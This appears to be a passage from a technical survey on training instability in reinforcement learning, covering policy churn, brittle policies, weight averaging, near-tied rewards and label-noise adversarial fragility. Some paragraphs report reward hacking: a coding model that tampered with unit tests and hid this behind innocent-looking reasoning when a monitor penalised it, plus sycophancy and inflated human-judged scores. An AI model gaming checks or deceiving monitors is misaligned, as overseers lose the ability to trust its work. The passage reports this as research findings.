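In the example, the learner jumps straight to each target. Suppose it moves only a fraction $\alpha$ of the way at each update, and let $g = \theta_1 - \theta_2$. The policy goes left when $g$ is positive and right when it is negative, so

$$g \leftarrow \begin{cases}(1-\alpha)\,g - \alpha & \text{if } g > 0\\ (1-\alpha)\,g + \alpha & \text{if } g < 0\end{cases}$$

With $\alpha = 0.1$, $g$ ends up alternating between about +0.05 and −0.05, and the policy changes direction at every update. If $\alpha$ shrinks gradually to zero, $g$ shrinks too and both parameters converge to 1.5, but the policy keeps switching. This combination is called chattering, and someone looking only at a chart of the parameters could think training had finished.

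Gopalan and Thoppe (2022), in *Demystifying Approximate Value-based RL with ε-greedy Exploration*, developed a general theory of this behaviour for value estimates that are linear in the parameters. The average update is then a linear function within each greedy region. On a boundary, the theory allows any weighted average of the updates on either side. In the example, the updates to $g$ at the boundary are $-\alpha$ and $+\alpha$, which average to zero with equal weights. The boundary is therefore a resting point, which Gopalan and Thoppe call a sliding-mode attractor, although neither region's update is zero there.

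In 1999, Sutton listed as an open question how good a chattering solution is guaranteed to be. Under the theory, there is in general no guarantee, because the attractors can correspond to poor policies. Gopalan and Thoppe demonstrate this with three runs of a simplified DQN (deep Q-network, a value-based method known for learning Atari games) on a task with only two situations and two actions in each. The learner could represent the correct values exactly, and all three runs started from the same parameters, with a nearly optimal policy. One run reached the best policy, one settled on a worse policy, and one ended up oscillating between two worse policies.

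The runs started from the same point, so random sampling must have determined which outcome each run reached. More data would not reliably help, because each outcome is stable once training reaches it. Gopalan and Thoppe show that such traps disappear when the learner stores a separate value for every action in every situation, but this is impossible for tasks as large as Atari games or language.

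### Policy churn

Noise can also push a policy across a boundary when no cycle exists. Suppose the estimated values of the two best actions differ by 0.1, and each update changes the difference by normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. One update then has a 16% chance of reversing their order. If the values differ by 0.3, the chance is only 0.13%.

Schaul, Barreto and colleagues (2022), in *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn*, measured how often the greedy action changes during training on Atari games. In a typical DQN run, a single update changed the greedy action in about 10% of all states, an effect they call policy churn. Over a run of 10 million updates, the greedy action in an average state changes about a million times. When they asked more than 50 practitioners how many updates it takes to change 10% of greedy actions, the median answer was 1,000.

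Most of this churn does not improve the policy. In Pong, about 5% of greedy actions still changed at each update after the policy had become arguably optimal. Schaul and colleagues suggest that many policies perform equally well. For example, going up and then left leads to the same place as going left and then up.

They do not think churn is the classical oscillation in Young and Sutton's example, which occurs because the learner cannot represent the values it needs. Their own networks should be able to represent any value function fairly accurately, and larger networks churned more. But enough capacity does not rule out this oscillation, because a large network still has to extrapolate values for situations the policy does not visit, and Young and Sutton report similar failures with neural networks.

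In a control experiment, Schaul and colleagues took a well-trained policy, fixed the distribution of its training data and used recorded returns as the targets. Changes in the policy could no longer affect the data or the targets, which removed the feedback that drives the classical cycle. Churn remained about as high. It fell sharply only when they trained just a linear function instead of the whole deep network. They conclude that churn requires both noisy updates and a network in which every update can affect all situations.

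Removing churn entirely can do harm, because churn makes the agent try different actions. DQN agents usually also take some random actions, but in many games they learned well without them. When Schaul and colleagues removed the random actions and had the agent act with a copy of the network refreshed only every 120,000 frames, performance collapsed in most games. Refreshing the copy about every 1,000 updates kept most of the benefit of churn, so the agents had far more churn than they needed.

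A policy that outputs probabilities can change more smoothly, since raising an action's probability from 49% to 51% hardly changes behaviour. Schaul and colleagues therefore thought churn might be much lower in methods that train such policies directly, but one preliminary result suggested it can be high in these methods too.

### Small parameter changes with large effects on the return

Churn changes many actions, often without affecting performance. But in robot control, a barely noticeable change in the policy can ruin its performance. Rahn, D'Oro and colleagues (2023) studied this in *Policy Optimization in a Noisy Neighborhood* using the return landscape, which maps each setting of the policy's parameters to the return the policy earns.

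Researchers took 600 policies from PPO, TD3 and SAC training runs on simulated walking and running tasks. They updated each policy once on each of 1,000 different batches of data, starting from the original policy each time, and measured the return after each update. The simulator and the tested policies were deterministic, so differences in return came only from the update.

Policies with the same average return often differed greatly in how much an update could damage them. For some policies, up to about 10% of individual updates cut the return to less than half its usual value. For example, two policies for the one-legged Hopper robot scored about the same. One had a curved gait that was sometimes faster but often failed after an update, while the other stayed upright and was very stable.

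Rahn and colleagues compared successful and failing policies that were each one update away from the same TD3 policy, and found that the failures usually came from a single mistake. In the walking task, the two policies collected rewards at almost the same rate until the failing one suddenly fell, which ended the episode. In the running task, where falls don't end the episode, the failing policy got stuck and only sometimes recovered. A policy that one update can turn into either a success or a failure lies close to a boundary between the two in parameter space, and performance oscillates when successive updates cross that boundary in both directions.

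In *Butterfly Effects of SGD Noise*, Block, Foster and colleagues (2023) found the same pattern in policies trained without reinforcement learning. They trained networks to imitate an expert on five simulated robot tasks, using 1,000 recorded episodes of 1,000 steps each. The expert and the simulator were deterministic, and the networks were large enough to copy the expert. The imitation error on held-out data fell smoothly, but the reward swung wildly, even between consecutive updates.

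These runs had no reward errors, importance ratios or changing targets, so performance can oscillate without any of them. Block and colleagues attribute the swings to noise from randomly choosing training batches, which the robot's own movement then amplifies. If a small deviation grows by 1% per step, it is about 21,000 times as large after 1,000 steps. The imitation error measures only one step at a time, so it does not capture this growth.

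Researchers tried 278 changes to the training procedure. Larger networks, different architectures, standard regularisation and fresh expert data at every update did not stop the oscillation. Much larger batches and a rapidly falling learning rate reduced it, as expected if batch noise is the cause, but both greatly increased the compute needed for training.

Larger batches may not always be enough. Wang, Herbert and Gao (2023) argue in *Fractal Landscapes in Policy Optimization* that in some control problems the optimization landscape is so rough that the policy gradient does not exist. In such cases, a larger batch cannot make the gradient estimate more accurate.

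### Weight averaging

The most effective remedy that Block and colleagues found was weight averaging. The trainer keeps a second copy of the parameters, $\bar\theta$, and moves it slightly towards the current parameters after every update:

$$\bar\theta_k = d\,\bar\theta_{k-1} + (1-d)\,\theta_k$$

The number $d$ is slightly below 1. Training continues with the ordinary parameters, and the averaged copy is the one to test and deploy. If the parameters fluctuated independently around a fixed point, a $d$ of 0.99 would reduce the fluctuations to about a fourteenth of their size. The real reduction is smaller because each update starts from the previous parameters, so successive values are not independent. The average also lags the current parameters by about 99 updates when $d$ is 0.99.

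Block and colleagues report that averaging greatly reduced the swings in reward across architectures and tasks, with almost no disadvantages. Averaging adds little overhead because it only requires storing and updating a second set of parameters.

The average of two good networks doesn't necessarily work, but averaging networks from a single training run probably does because the average stays within a region of working policies. Rahn and colleagues drew straight lines in parameter space between pairs of trained policies and tested 100 points along each line. The return almost never collapsed between policies from the same run, even when they were more than 100,000 updates apart, but it often did between policies from different runs. Averaging separately trained networks would therefore be risky.

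Weight averaging cannot fix a cycle like Young and Sutton's. The average of the two targets, (0, 1) and (3, 2), is (1.5, 1.5), which lies on the boundary between the greedy regions, so the averaged policy's direction depends on how the software breaks ties. Block and colleagues' results come from imitation, where the target stays fixed, so they do not show how well averaging works when changes to the policy keep moving the target.

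### Rejecting harmful updates

Another approach is to undo updates that make the policy worse. *Ctrl-Z* (Dasagi, Bruce and colleagues, 2019) keeps a history of earlier parameters and returns to them whenever a statistical test shows a significant drop in performance. This improved on DDPG, an older robot-control method, in five of six environments, and did not lower performance with TD3, which is already more stable.

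A policy can perform well and still fail after one more update, so Rahn and colleagues also test how each new policy responds to further updates. Their procedure makes many trial updates from the current policy and from the proposed one, and measures the return after each. It then compares the two policies by the average of their worst returns, called the conditional value at risk (CVaR). If the proposed policy's CVaR is too low, the procedure discards the update.

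Over 40 updates, this lowered the risk of sudden failure more than ordinary TD3 training did. However, with 100 trial updates and episodes of 1,000 steps, the test takes 100,000 simulator steps for each side of a comparison. Using fewer trials can miss rare failures. If 1% of updates are harmful, a sample of 20 has an 82% chance of containing none of them. The test also relies on the recorded reward, so it cannot detect a policy that exploits a systematic grading error.

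### Penalising extreme returns

Jabs, Mohan and Lindauer (2026), in *Moments Matter*, look for a cheaper way to reach stable policies. They replace PPO's value network with one that predicts the whole distribution of returns, and subtract a penalty from the advantage when this distribution is lopsided (high skewness) or has heavy tails (high kurtosis):

$$\hat A_t \leftarrow \hat A_t - w\,\mathrm{Kurt}(Z(s_t))$$

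$Z(s_t)$ is the predicted distribution in situation $s_t$, and $w$ sets the strength of the penalty. During training, the method does not measure returns after trial updates. Jabs and colleagues assume that avoiding extreme predicted returns will also make the policy less sensitive to updates.

The experiment covered four tasks, with ten runs each. The table shows the standard deviation of the return after a single update, so lower values are better.

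| Task | PPO | Update rejection | Distribution only | Kurtosis penalty | Skewness penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 106 | 89 | 94 | 77 | 98 |
| HalfCheetah | 265 | 370 | 313 | 413 | 288 |
| Hopper | 234 | 207 | 234 | 58 | 142 |
| Walker2D | 799 | 643 | 1,246 | 196 | 227 |

The kurtosis penalty reduced the spread by about 75% on Hopper and Walker2D, with similar final returns, but increased it by 56% on HalfCheetah. Update rejection reduced the spread by 12% to 20% on three tasks but also increased it on HalfCheetah.

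Jabs and colleagues attribute the exception to how well PPO's value network tracks the real variation in returns. The correlation between the two was 0.74 on HalfCheetah, 0.50 on Hopper, 0.49 on Ant and 0.20 on Walker2D. They argue that ordinary PPO is already stable when the correlation is high. Four tasks are too few to establish this, and the penalty helped Hopper far more than Ant even though their correlations were almost the same.

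As written, the penalty depends on the situation but not on the action, so subtracting it from the advantage does not change the expected policy gradient, just as subtracting a baseline does not. The penalty must then work in some other way, perhaps by changing which samples PPO clips. The gains on Hopper and Walker2D are large, but it is unclear whether they come from avoiding situations with extreme returns.

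### Training with perturbed parameters

A more direct way to find stable policies is to perturb the parameters during training, as evolution strategies do. They try many random changes and move towards those that score best, which favours policies whose neighbours also do well. *Continual Reinforcement Learning with Neuroevolution* (2026) measured how large random parameter changes must be before most of 64 altered copies of a policy fail the task. On simple control and grid-world tasks, policies from evolution strategies tolerated changes 2.2 to 5.7 times as large as PPO policies did, depending on the criterion. Sensitivity to parameter changes therefore depends on the training method as well as the task.

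Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Perturbation Robust Policies for LLM Agents with Stable Optimization*, applied a related idea to language models that act as agents. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on WebShop, where the model must find and buy products, and on ALFWorld, a set of text-based household tasks. They then added random noise to the trained networks, pruned them (removed parts of them) or quantised them.

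During training, SPrPO multiplies signals inside the network by random factors close to 1, using less noise where the policy is more sensitive. It estimates this sensitivity by processing the latest batch once more. Adding the same amount of noise everywhere did not help. The table gives the share of WebShop tasks solved, averaged over three runs.

| Change to the trained network | Standard training | Uniform noise | SPrPO |
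|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.0% | 50.6% | 60.0% |
| Random noise, standard deviation 0.2 | 18.7% | 17.9% | 30.1% |
| Randomly dropping 5% of channels | 12.2% | 11.3% | 20.9% |
| Pruning 20% of channels | 2.3% | 0.3% | 12.4% |
| Pruning 40% of single weights | 42.0% | 34.3% | 50.2% |
| Storing weights with 6 bits | 45.2% | 39.8% | 55.7% |

SPrPO did best in every comparison, but its success rate fell by about half under random noise, by about two thirds when channels were dropped at random, and by about four fifths when they were pruned. With 4-bit weights, every method's success rate fell below 10%.

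Task length cannot be the whole reason agents are fragile. Wang, Li and colleagues argue that they are fragile because one wrong action early in a long task can spoil the rest, but under random noise the standard policy kept 74% of its original success rate on ALFWorld, which allows up to 50 actions, and only 33% on WebShop, which allows 15. The noise was also much larger than a normal training update, so the experiment shows that the finished policy is brittle but provides little evidence about whether its performance oscillated during training.

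### Repetition and collapse in language-model agents

Agents that act over several turns can also collapse after training successfully for a while. In *RAGEN* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), small Qwen2.5 models learned simple games with PPO or GRPO. On a two-option gambling task, the models' reasoning was varied early in training, but later they repeated the same phrases and performance fell. *RAGEN* calls this an echo trap, because the model learns from its own increasingly uniform answers.

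The spread of rewards among attempts at the same task often changed before performance did. With PPO on Frozen Lake, a game of crossing slippery ice, the spread dropped sharply at step 40 and the average reward collapsed at step 90. In the gambling task, the spread reached its lowest point around step 70, the reward peaked at step 120, and large gradient spikes appeared at step 170. In Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, the spread gave no early warning because it fell at the same time as the reward, near step 10.

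The spread in rewards also falls when learning succeeds, because a policy that solves a task every time always gets the same reward. A falling spread alone does not distinguish a good policy from a repetitive one. The paper therefore also tracks entropy, which declined steadily in the stable runs and changed erratically in several that collapsed.

The proposed remedy is to train only on the prompts whose rewards vary most across attempts. With PPO on Frozen Lake, keeping the top 75% of prompts delayed the collapse from step 100 to step 140, and keeping the top 50% prevented it for the rest of the run. GRPO benefited less. The trainer still has to generate all the attempts before it can discard any.

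This filter is risky when rewards are noisy, because it cannot distinguish real differences in behaviour from scoring errors. In the earlier group of eight answers, a single faulty score of 100 raised the standard deviation of the rewards from 0.23 to 33, so the filter would rank that prompt among the most useful in the batch.

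## When near-equal rewards make the best policy flip

Training can settle without oscillating and still produce a brittle policy, because a tiny difference in rewards may determine which policy it moves towards, as in the earlier example of the answer with a caveat. In *The Policy Cliff*, Xu (2025) develops a general theory of this effect and argues that it explains many failures of language models trained by reinforcement learning.

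### Smooth values and abrupt choices

Xu splits the route from the reward to the best policy into two steps. The first leads from the reward $R$ to the optimal action values. $Q^*_R(s,a)$ is the total reward the policy can expect if it takes action $a$ in situation $s$ and acts as well as possible afterwards. Small changes in the reward produce limited changes in these values:

$$\max_{s,a}|Q^*_{R_1}-Q^*_{R_2}| \le \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\max_{s,a}|R_1-R_2|$$

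The discount factor $\gamma$ is below 1, so each later reward counts less than the one before. If every reward changes by at most $\delta$, the total changes by at most $\delta + \gamma\delta + \gamma^2\delta + \dots$, which sums to $\delta/(1-\gamma)$. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward change of 0.001 moves the values by at most 0.1.

GRPO does not discount ($\gamma = 1$), so this bound is infinite. But when only the finished answer earns a reward, the values cannot change by more than the reward does.

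The second step picks the action with the highest value. If that value exceeds all others by at least $g$, value errors smaller than $g/2$ cannot change the choice. If two actions tie for the highest value, an arbitrarily small error can change which one is chosen. Xu proves this by raising the value of one tied action by $\varepsilon$ and computing the rewards that would produce the new values, which differ from the original rewards by at most $(1+\gamma)\varepsilon$.

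A policy that chooses evenly among tied actions still jumps when the tie breaks. With ten tied actions, each has a probability of 10%, but the slightest lead for one raises its probability to 100%.

An action's value can change only a little, so one that was clearly worse than the best cannot suddenly join the best ones. The policy therefore flips only between near-tied actions, which barely lowers the recorded reward. The flip does harm when those actions differ in a way that people care about but the reward leaves out.

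### Why ties are common

Xu points out that a verifier that gives every correct answer a reward of 1 creates many ties. A careful derivation earns the same reward as a lucky guess followed by an invented justification. If the verifier checks only the final number, a correct answer that ignores the requested format or language also earns that reward.

Single tokens also tie. Without discounting, a token has an optimal value of 1 whenever a correct answer is still reachable after it. A language model can write that it made a mistake and start again, so almost every token early in a long answer ties for best. Discounting would break some of these ties in favour of shorter answers. Xu's theorems assume discounting, although the paper also treats short and long correct answers as tied.

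### Two actions and an entropy bonus

Suppose a policy chooses between A and B, and let $g$ be A's reward minus B's. If $g$ rises from $-0.01$ to $+0.01$, a greedy policy switches from always choosing B to always choosing A.

An entropy bonus with weight $\alpha$, called the temperature, changes the objective to $pg + \alpha H(p)$, where $p$ is the probability of A and $H$ is the entropy. Setting the derivative to zero gives

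$$g = \alpha\ln\frac{p}{1-p}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-g/\alpha}}$$

This is the softmax policy. The table gives its probability of choosing A.

| Temperature | $g = -0.01$ | $g = +0.01$ | $g = +0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (greedy) | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.001 | 0.005% | 99.995% | over 99.99% |
| 0.01 | 26.9% | 73.1% | over 99.99% |
| 0.1 | 47.5% | 52.5% | 99.3% |
| 1 | 49.8% | 50.2% | 62.2% |

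Xu proves the general result. If no reward changes by more than $\delta$, the share of probability that moves in any situation is at most

$$\frac{\delta}{2\alpha(1-\gamma)}$$

The two-action case has no later rewards, so $\gamma$ is 0. At a temperature of 0.1, raising A's reward by 0.01 and lowering B's by 0.01 can then move at most 5% of the probability, which is almost exactly the shift shown in the table.

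The smoother policy gives up some reward. At a temperature of 0.1 and a gap of 0.01, it picks the worse action 47.5% of the time but loses only 0.005 in reward on average. At a temperature of 1 and a gap of 0.5, it picks the worse action 38% of the time and loses 0.19.

With many bad alternatives, the policy can lose far more reward. Suppose one token has a reward of 1 and the other 99,999 tokens in the vocabulary have a reward of 0. At a temperature of 0.1, the right token is about 22,000 times as likely as any single wrong one, but the policy still picks it only 18% of the time because there are so many wrong ones.

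A KL penalty avoids this problem because its best policy multiplies the reference policy's probabilities by $e^{Q/\beta}$, so tokens that started out very unlikely need a large lead in value to become likely. Xu presents the penalty mainly as a way to choose among tied policies, but the bound for the entropy bonus also holds for it, with $\beta$ in place of $\alpha$. A smaller $\beta$ gives less protection. With *DeepSeekMath*'s $\beta$ of 0.04, a reward difference of 0.01 multiplies the odds between two answers by 1.28. With a $\beta$ of 0.001, it multiplies them by about 22,000, so the policy still flips in practice even though it is continuous in theory.

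Neither remedy helps if the deployed model always outputs its most likely token. A change from 47.5% to 52.5% then switches the output completely.

### Partly trained policies

Xu's theorems describe the best possible policy, but training usually stops well before reaching it. Advantages during training depend on how often the current policy succeeds, so tokens with equal optimal values need not be tied. If the policy solves a problem 62% of the time after one token and 58% after another, the first token has the higher advantage. The difference disappears only as both success rates approach 100%, so ties should matter most late in successful training.

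Gradient updates also shift a policy only gradually when the difference in reward is small. Suppose a policy gives each of two right answers half of the time, the reward for one is 0.01 higher, and the learning rate is 0.1. If the advantage is the reward minus the policy's average reward, the probability of the higher-reward answer reaches 56% after 1,000 average updates and 99% after about 108,000.

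GRPO can remove this delay. If all the answers in a group are right, the 0.01 is the only difference between their rewards, and dividing by the standard deviation scales it up to a normal-sized advantage. With large groups, the policy then reaches 99% after about 200 updates, whether the difference is 0.01 or 1. When a group also contains wrong answers, the gap between right and wrong rewards accounts for most of the standard deviation, so the 0.01 has little effect. This calculation suggests GRPO is most sensitive to tiny reward differences on problems the policy already solves.

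The training algorithm matters in other ways too. *Training instability in deep learning follows low-dimensional dynamical principles* (2026) describes experiments that disturbed several algorithms while they trained on simulated robots. On HalfCheetah, a single spike in the learning rate caused PPO to collapse permanently, while SAC and TD3, which had reached comparable returns, kept learning. The algorithms also differed in their sensitivity to reward scale. Multiplying every reward by the same positive number does not change which policy earns the most, so a theory of the reward-maximising policy cannot explain this difference.

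### Training with slightly changed rewards

Xu tested the theory on a multimodal model based on Qwen2.5-VL-72B-Instruct. Its training prompts covered safety, human values and general tasks, and each category had its own reward model. The experiment compared three trained models:

| Model | Reward models | Training prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Original | All |
| 2 | Slightly modified safety model, the other two unchanged | All |
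| 3 | Original | About 200 removed |

Human annotators had found the 200 prompts hard to classify as unsafe or normal. Xu reports significant and widespread performance shifts between models 1 and 2, and a large difference between models 1 and 3, on safety and human-values benchmarks that differed from the training data.

This is weak evidence for the theory. Xu does not give the size of the change to the safety reward model and mentions no repeat runs. Two runs with identical rewards can finish several points apart, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of the reward from chance. However, the training combined group-normalised advantages with a KL coefficient of 0.001, which would make a flip likely.

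A better test would change the reward in measured steps and train several models at each step. If the theory applies to trained models, their behaviour should switch abruptly when the ranking of two nearly tied options reverses, and the switch should be much larger than the variation between runs with the same reward. Xu acknowledges that the theory still lacks systematic quantitative tests.

### Published failures that Xu reinterprets

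Most of the paper's evidence comes from other researchers' experiments, which were not designed to test its theory. Baker and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model on coding tasks with a grader that checked only whether unit tests passed, and the model learned to tamper with the tests. When they added a penalty for reasoning that a monitor flagged as cheating, the model learned to write innocent-looking reasoning while still tampering with the tests.

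Xu sees this as a jump between near-tied strategies, but hidden cheating earned more reward than open cheating under the new reward function, which is enough to explain the change without a tie. Xu also concedes that the penalty may have been a large change.

In another case, Fu and colleagues found that reinforcement learning for mathematical reasoning made models worse at following instructions. Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy rose from 13.6% to 28.4%, but the share of its answers that met every constraint in the prompt fell from 16.0% to 10.5%. For Qwen2.5-1.5B, the share fell only from 10.0% to 9.5%. Xu's explanation is that the reward ignored the constraints, so answers that met them scored no higher than answers that didn't. This is plausible, but the decline varies between models, and there is no sign of a sudden flip in these numbers.

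In a study by Wen and colleagues, training on human feedback raised the model's performance as judged by human evaluators by 9.4 points, while its true performance fell by 1.8. Xu also briefly mentions sycophancy (excessive flattery and agreement), which OpenAI reported in GPT-4o in 2025, as one of the failures that motivate the theory.

All these results fit a simpler explanation, that the reward was wrong or incomplete and the policy learned to maximise it. None of the experiments varied the reward in small steps, so they cannot show whether a small change would have been enough to flip the policy.

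### Tie-breaking rewards

The same sensitivity can be useful. If two behaviours earn equal rewards, a trainer can add a small bonus for the preferred one, and the best policy will always choose it. Xu's examples are a bonus for answers in a required format and a penalty for unnecessary length. The bonus also protects against small errors, because if it puts the preferred behaviour 0.05 ahead, errors of less than 0.025 in each score cannot reverse the order.

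Aggarwal and Welleck used a reward of this kind to control the length of a model's reasoning. A right answer added 1 to the reward, and each token above or below the length requested in the prompt subtracted 0.0003. According to Xu, the trained model followed the requested lengths and solved more problems than a baseline with a hard token limit.

This penalty is too large to serve only as a tie-breaker between equally good answers. Missing the target by 1,000 tokens lowers the reward by 0.3. If an extra 1,000 tokens beyond the target would raise the chance of a right answer from 60% to 85%, the reward-maximising policy leaves them out, because they add 0.25 to the expected reward and the penalty subtracts 0.3. A tie-breaker has to be smaller than any difference in correctness that the trainer wants to preserve, but larger than the errors it has to outweigh.

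Grading errors also break ties. Suppose an answer matcher accepts every right answer written as a decimal but rejects 1% of those written as fractions. The matcher is at least 99% accurate on right answers, yet the policy that maximises reward never writes a fraction. This may not matter for fractions, but the same arithmetic applies if a confident tone earns slightly more reward than an honest statement of doubt.

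Potential-based shaping is an alternative way to speed up learning. It assigns each situation a number, its potential, and adds the change in potential to the reward at every step. Gains and losses of potential cancel around any loop, so the policy cannot collect extra reward by going in circles. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) states that this leaves the optimal policy unchanged. Shaping therefore cannot break a tie between two optimal policies, although it may affect which one training finds first.

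### When a small error turns reinforcement into suppression

A policy-gradient update raises or lowers the probability of each answer depending on the sign of its advantage. When an answer's reward is close to the group's average, a small reward error can flip that sign and push the probability the wrong way. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ono, Ackermann and colleagues, 2026) measures how easily this can happen for each answer.

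Their reward model turns answer $j$ into a list of numbers $h_j$, called features, and computes the score $w^\top h_j + b$ from them. With Dr. GRPO, the advantage is $A_j = w^\top(h_j-\bar h)$, where $\bar h$ is the average of the group's features. Changing the weights $w$ by a vector of length $\epsilon$ changes this advantage by at most $\epsilon\lVert h_j-\bar h\rVert$. The smallest change that can flip its sign is therefore

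$$\Delta_j = \frac{|A_j|}{\lVert h_j-\bar h\rVert}$$

An answer has a small $\Delta_j$ if its score is close to the average or its features are unusual for the group. The method, SignCert-PO, multiplies each answer's advantage by $1-\epsilon/\Delta_j$. It sets $\epsilon$ so that a chosen share of the batch, between 10% and 50% in the tests, has a $\Delta_j$ below $\epsilon$. Those answers get a negative weight, which reverses their effect on the policy. The table shows four answers with $\epsilon = 0.1$.

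| Advantage | Distance from average features | $\Delta_j$ | Weight | New advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +0.50 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.8 | +0.40 |
| +0.50 | 10 | 0.05 | −1 | −0.50 |
| +0.01 | 10 | 0.001 | −99 | −0.99 |
| −0.01 | 10 | 0.001 | −99 | +0.99 |

The original advantages in the last two rows differ by only 0.02, but SignCert-PO strongly suppresses one answer and strongly reinforces the other. The method therefore creates a new abrupt boundary at an advantage of zero. Replacing negative weights with zero would remove this boundary, but Ono and colleagues keep the negative weights.

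They tested the method on summarising Reddit posts (TL;DR) and following general instructions (AlpacaFarm). In place of humans, a stronger model labelled the data for training a smaller reward model and judged the final policies. It was not used during the reinforcement learning. The table gives the share of comparisons each policy won against a reference answer. The fourth column shows the best result from three other methods that guard against reward-model errors.

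| Task and policy | Before training | Dr. GRPO | Best other method | SignCert-PO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TL;DR, Pythia 1B | 15.7% | 21.0% | 47.0% | 60.0% |
| TL;DR, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 27.3% | 66.9% | 78.3% | 66.0% |
| TL;DR, Pythia 2.8B | 25.2% | 63.6% | 69.1% | 72.0% |
| TL;DR, Qwen2.5 3B | 35.6% | 89.9% | 90.0% | 91.2% |
| AlpacaFarm, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 37.8% | 26.9% | 38.3% | 48.6% |
| AlpacaFarm, Qwen2.5 3B | 47.9% | 42.3% | 48.6% | 50.8% |

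SignCert-PO scored highest in five of the six settings and added almost no training time. Its largest lead over Dr. GRPO, 39 points with Pythia 1B, came mostly from preventing a late decline. Dr. GRPO peaked at 55.8%, compared with 62.1% for SignCert-PO. Stopping Dr. GRPO at its peak could have avoided most of the gap, but the recorded reward didn't show when to stop, because it kept rising while the true quality fell.

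Ono and colleagues also measured the share of answers whose advantage had the wrong sign. This share grew during training under Dr. GRPO and stayed substantially lower under SignCert-PO. The formula for $\Delta_j$ covers changes only to the final weights $w$, but its ranking of answers matched their sensitivity to noise in the whole reward model fairly well (rank correlation 0.72).

The reported scores are probably somewhat optimistic because Ono and colleagues chose every method's settings by its win rate on the evaluation prompts. For the 2.8- and 3-billion-parameter policies, they tried several values of SignCert-PO's main setting but did not tune Dr. GRPO's KL coefficient. In a single run with a 6.9-billion-parameter policy, SignCert-PO led by only 1.7 points (89.0% to 87.3%).

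SignCert-PO does not replace the KL penalty, since true quality collapsed under both methods when the KL coefficient was 0.001. It also does not address large errors in the size of a reward. Ono and colleagues note that one very wrong score can shift the group's average and flip the signs of other answers' advantages, as the faulty score of 100 did in the earlier group of eight.

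## How wrong labels create fragile boundaries between inputs

A slight change in input can also make a policy switch its behaviour. One cause is wrong labels in the training data, an effect researchers have studied mainly in image classifiers, which are networks trained on images labelled by class. An adversarial example is an input altered very slightly to make a network answer wrongly. The adversarial error is the share of inputs for which an alteration within a given limit, the perturbation budget, produces a wrong answer.

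Large networks can fit every training label, including the wrong ones, and still classify new images well. Statisticians call this benign overfitting. *How benign is benign overfitting?* (Sanyal, Dokania and colleagues, 2020) showed that it can still leave a network vulnerable to small input changes, because a network that has learned a wrong label misclassifies that example and usually a small region around it. With enough such regions, most correctly classified inputs lie close to one.

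### A wrong label in every neighbourhood

Suppose the inputs are points on a plane that fall equally often into 100 discs of radius 1. The discs are far apart. There are two classes, and all the points in a disc belong to the same class. Each training label has a 1% chance of being wrong. With 76,000 training examples, a disc contains about 760, of which 7.6 have wrong labels on average. The chance that a disc contains no wrong labels is about $e^{-7.6}$, or 0.05%, so the chance that all 100 discs contain at least one wrong label is about 95%.

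Two points in the same disc are at most 2 apart, so an attacker who can move an input by 2 can always reach a mislabelled training point. A network that fits all the labels gives the wrong class there, so its adversarial error is 100%. Its ordinary test error can still be zero if it is wrong only at the mislabelled points, because new inputs almost never land exactly on them.

The theorem of Sanyal and colleagues generalises this example. Suppose $k$ balls of radius $\rho$ together contain a share $c_1$ of the inputs, each ball has probability at least $c_2/k$ and contains one class, and each label is wrong with probability $\eta$. If the number of training examples $m$ satisfies

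$$m \ge \frac{k}{\eta\,c_2}\,\ln\frac{k}{\delta}$$

then with probability at least $1-\delta$, every classifier that fits all the labels has an adversarial error of at least $c_1$ at a budget of $2\rho$. The result holds for any kind of classifier.

### Results on MNIST and CIFAR-10

Sanyal and colleagues first tested this on 4,000 noisy copies of two handwritten digits, a 0 and a 1, with some labels flipped. The network could not fit the wrong labels when the copies were nearly identical, and it stayed robust. When the copies varied more, it fitted all the wrong labels, and at some noise rates the adversarial error rose sharply while the test error stayed near zero.

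Most of the adversarial examples lay close to mislabelled training examples in the network's internal representation. This supports the proposed mechanism more directly than the rise in adversarial error, which could have other causes. On the full MNIST dataset of handwritten digits, adversarial error also grew much faster with label noise than test error did.

The pattern also appears on CIFAR-10 photographs. *A Law of Adversarial Risk, Interpolation, and Label Noise* (Paleka and Sanyal, 2022) reports that an attack needed only a quarter of the perturbation budget to reach an adversarial error of about 80% when label noise was 70% rather than 10%.

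### Why networks are more fragile than the theorem requires

Paleka and Sanyal also proved a stronger theorem that does not assume dense balls with one class each. Suppose a bounded region contains a share $\mu$ of the inputs and can be covered by $N$ balls whose radius is half the budget. With at least $(8N/\mu\eta)\ln(2N/\delta)$ examples, a classifier that fits every label has an adversarial error of at least $\mu/4$.

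In high dimensions, $N$ is enormous. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, so covering every possible image with cubes whose sides are a fifth of the brightness range takes $5^{784}$ cubes, or about $10^{548}$. Yet networks become vulnerable with only 50,000 training images. Real images fill only a small part of this space, but that doesn't fully explain the difference, because the formula would match the CIFAR-10 results only if the photographs varied in fewer than two dimensions.

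Paleka and Sanyal construct a high-dimensional problem in which a classifier can fit exponentially many noisy labels and remain robust, so a better proof cannot remove the difficulty without further assumptions. Fitting wrong labels does not by itself explain the fragility seen in practice, so the way networks fit them must also matter.

Paleka and Sanyal's suggested explanation is that networks make the regions they misclassify larger than necessary. In their example, all inputs lie on a line, and the region around a mislabelled point is shaped like a T standing on that line. Ordinary inputs rarely fall in the narrow stem, but a small upward shift moves many of them into the wide head. This example is an illustration, and their conjecture that simple neural networks behave similarly is unproven.

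### Why human labelling errors do less harm

Random label errors are close to the worst case. Paleka and Sanyal compared them with wrong labels chosen by an attacker and found that, with twice the perturbation budget and somewhat more data, random errors cause at least half as much adversarial error as the attacker's labels.

Paleka and Sanyal found that human labelling errors made networks less vulnerable than uniform random errors did at the same rate. This held on both CIFAR-10, where about 9% of the human labels were wrong, and CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, where about 40% were wrong. On CIFAR-10, the network trained on human labels was almost as robust as one trained on clean labels.

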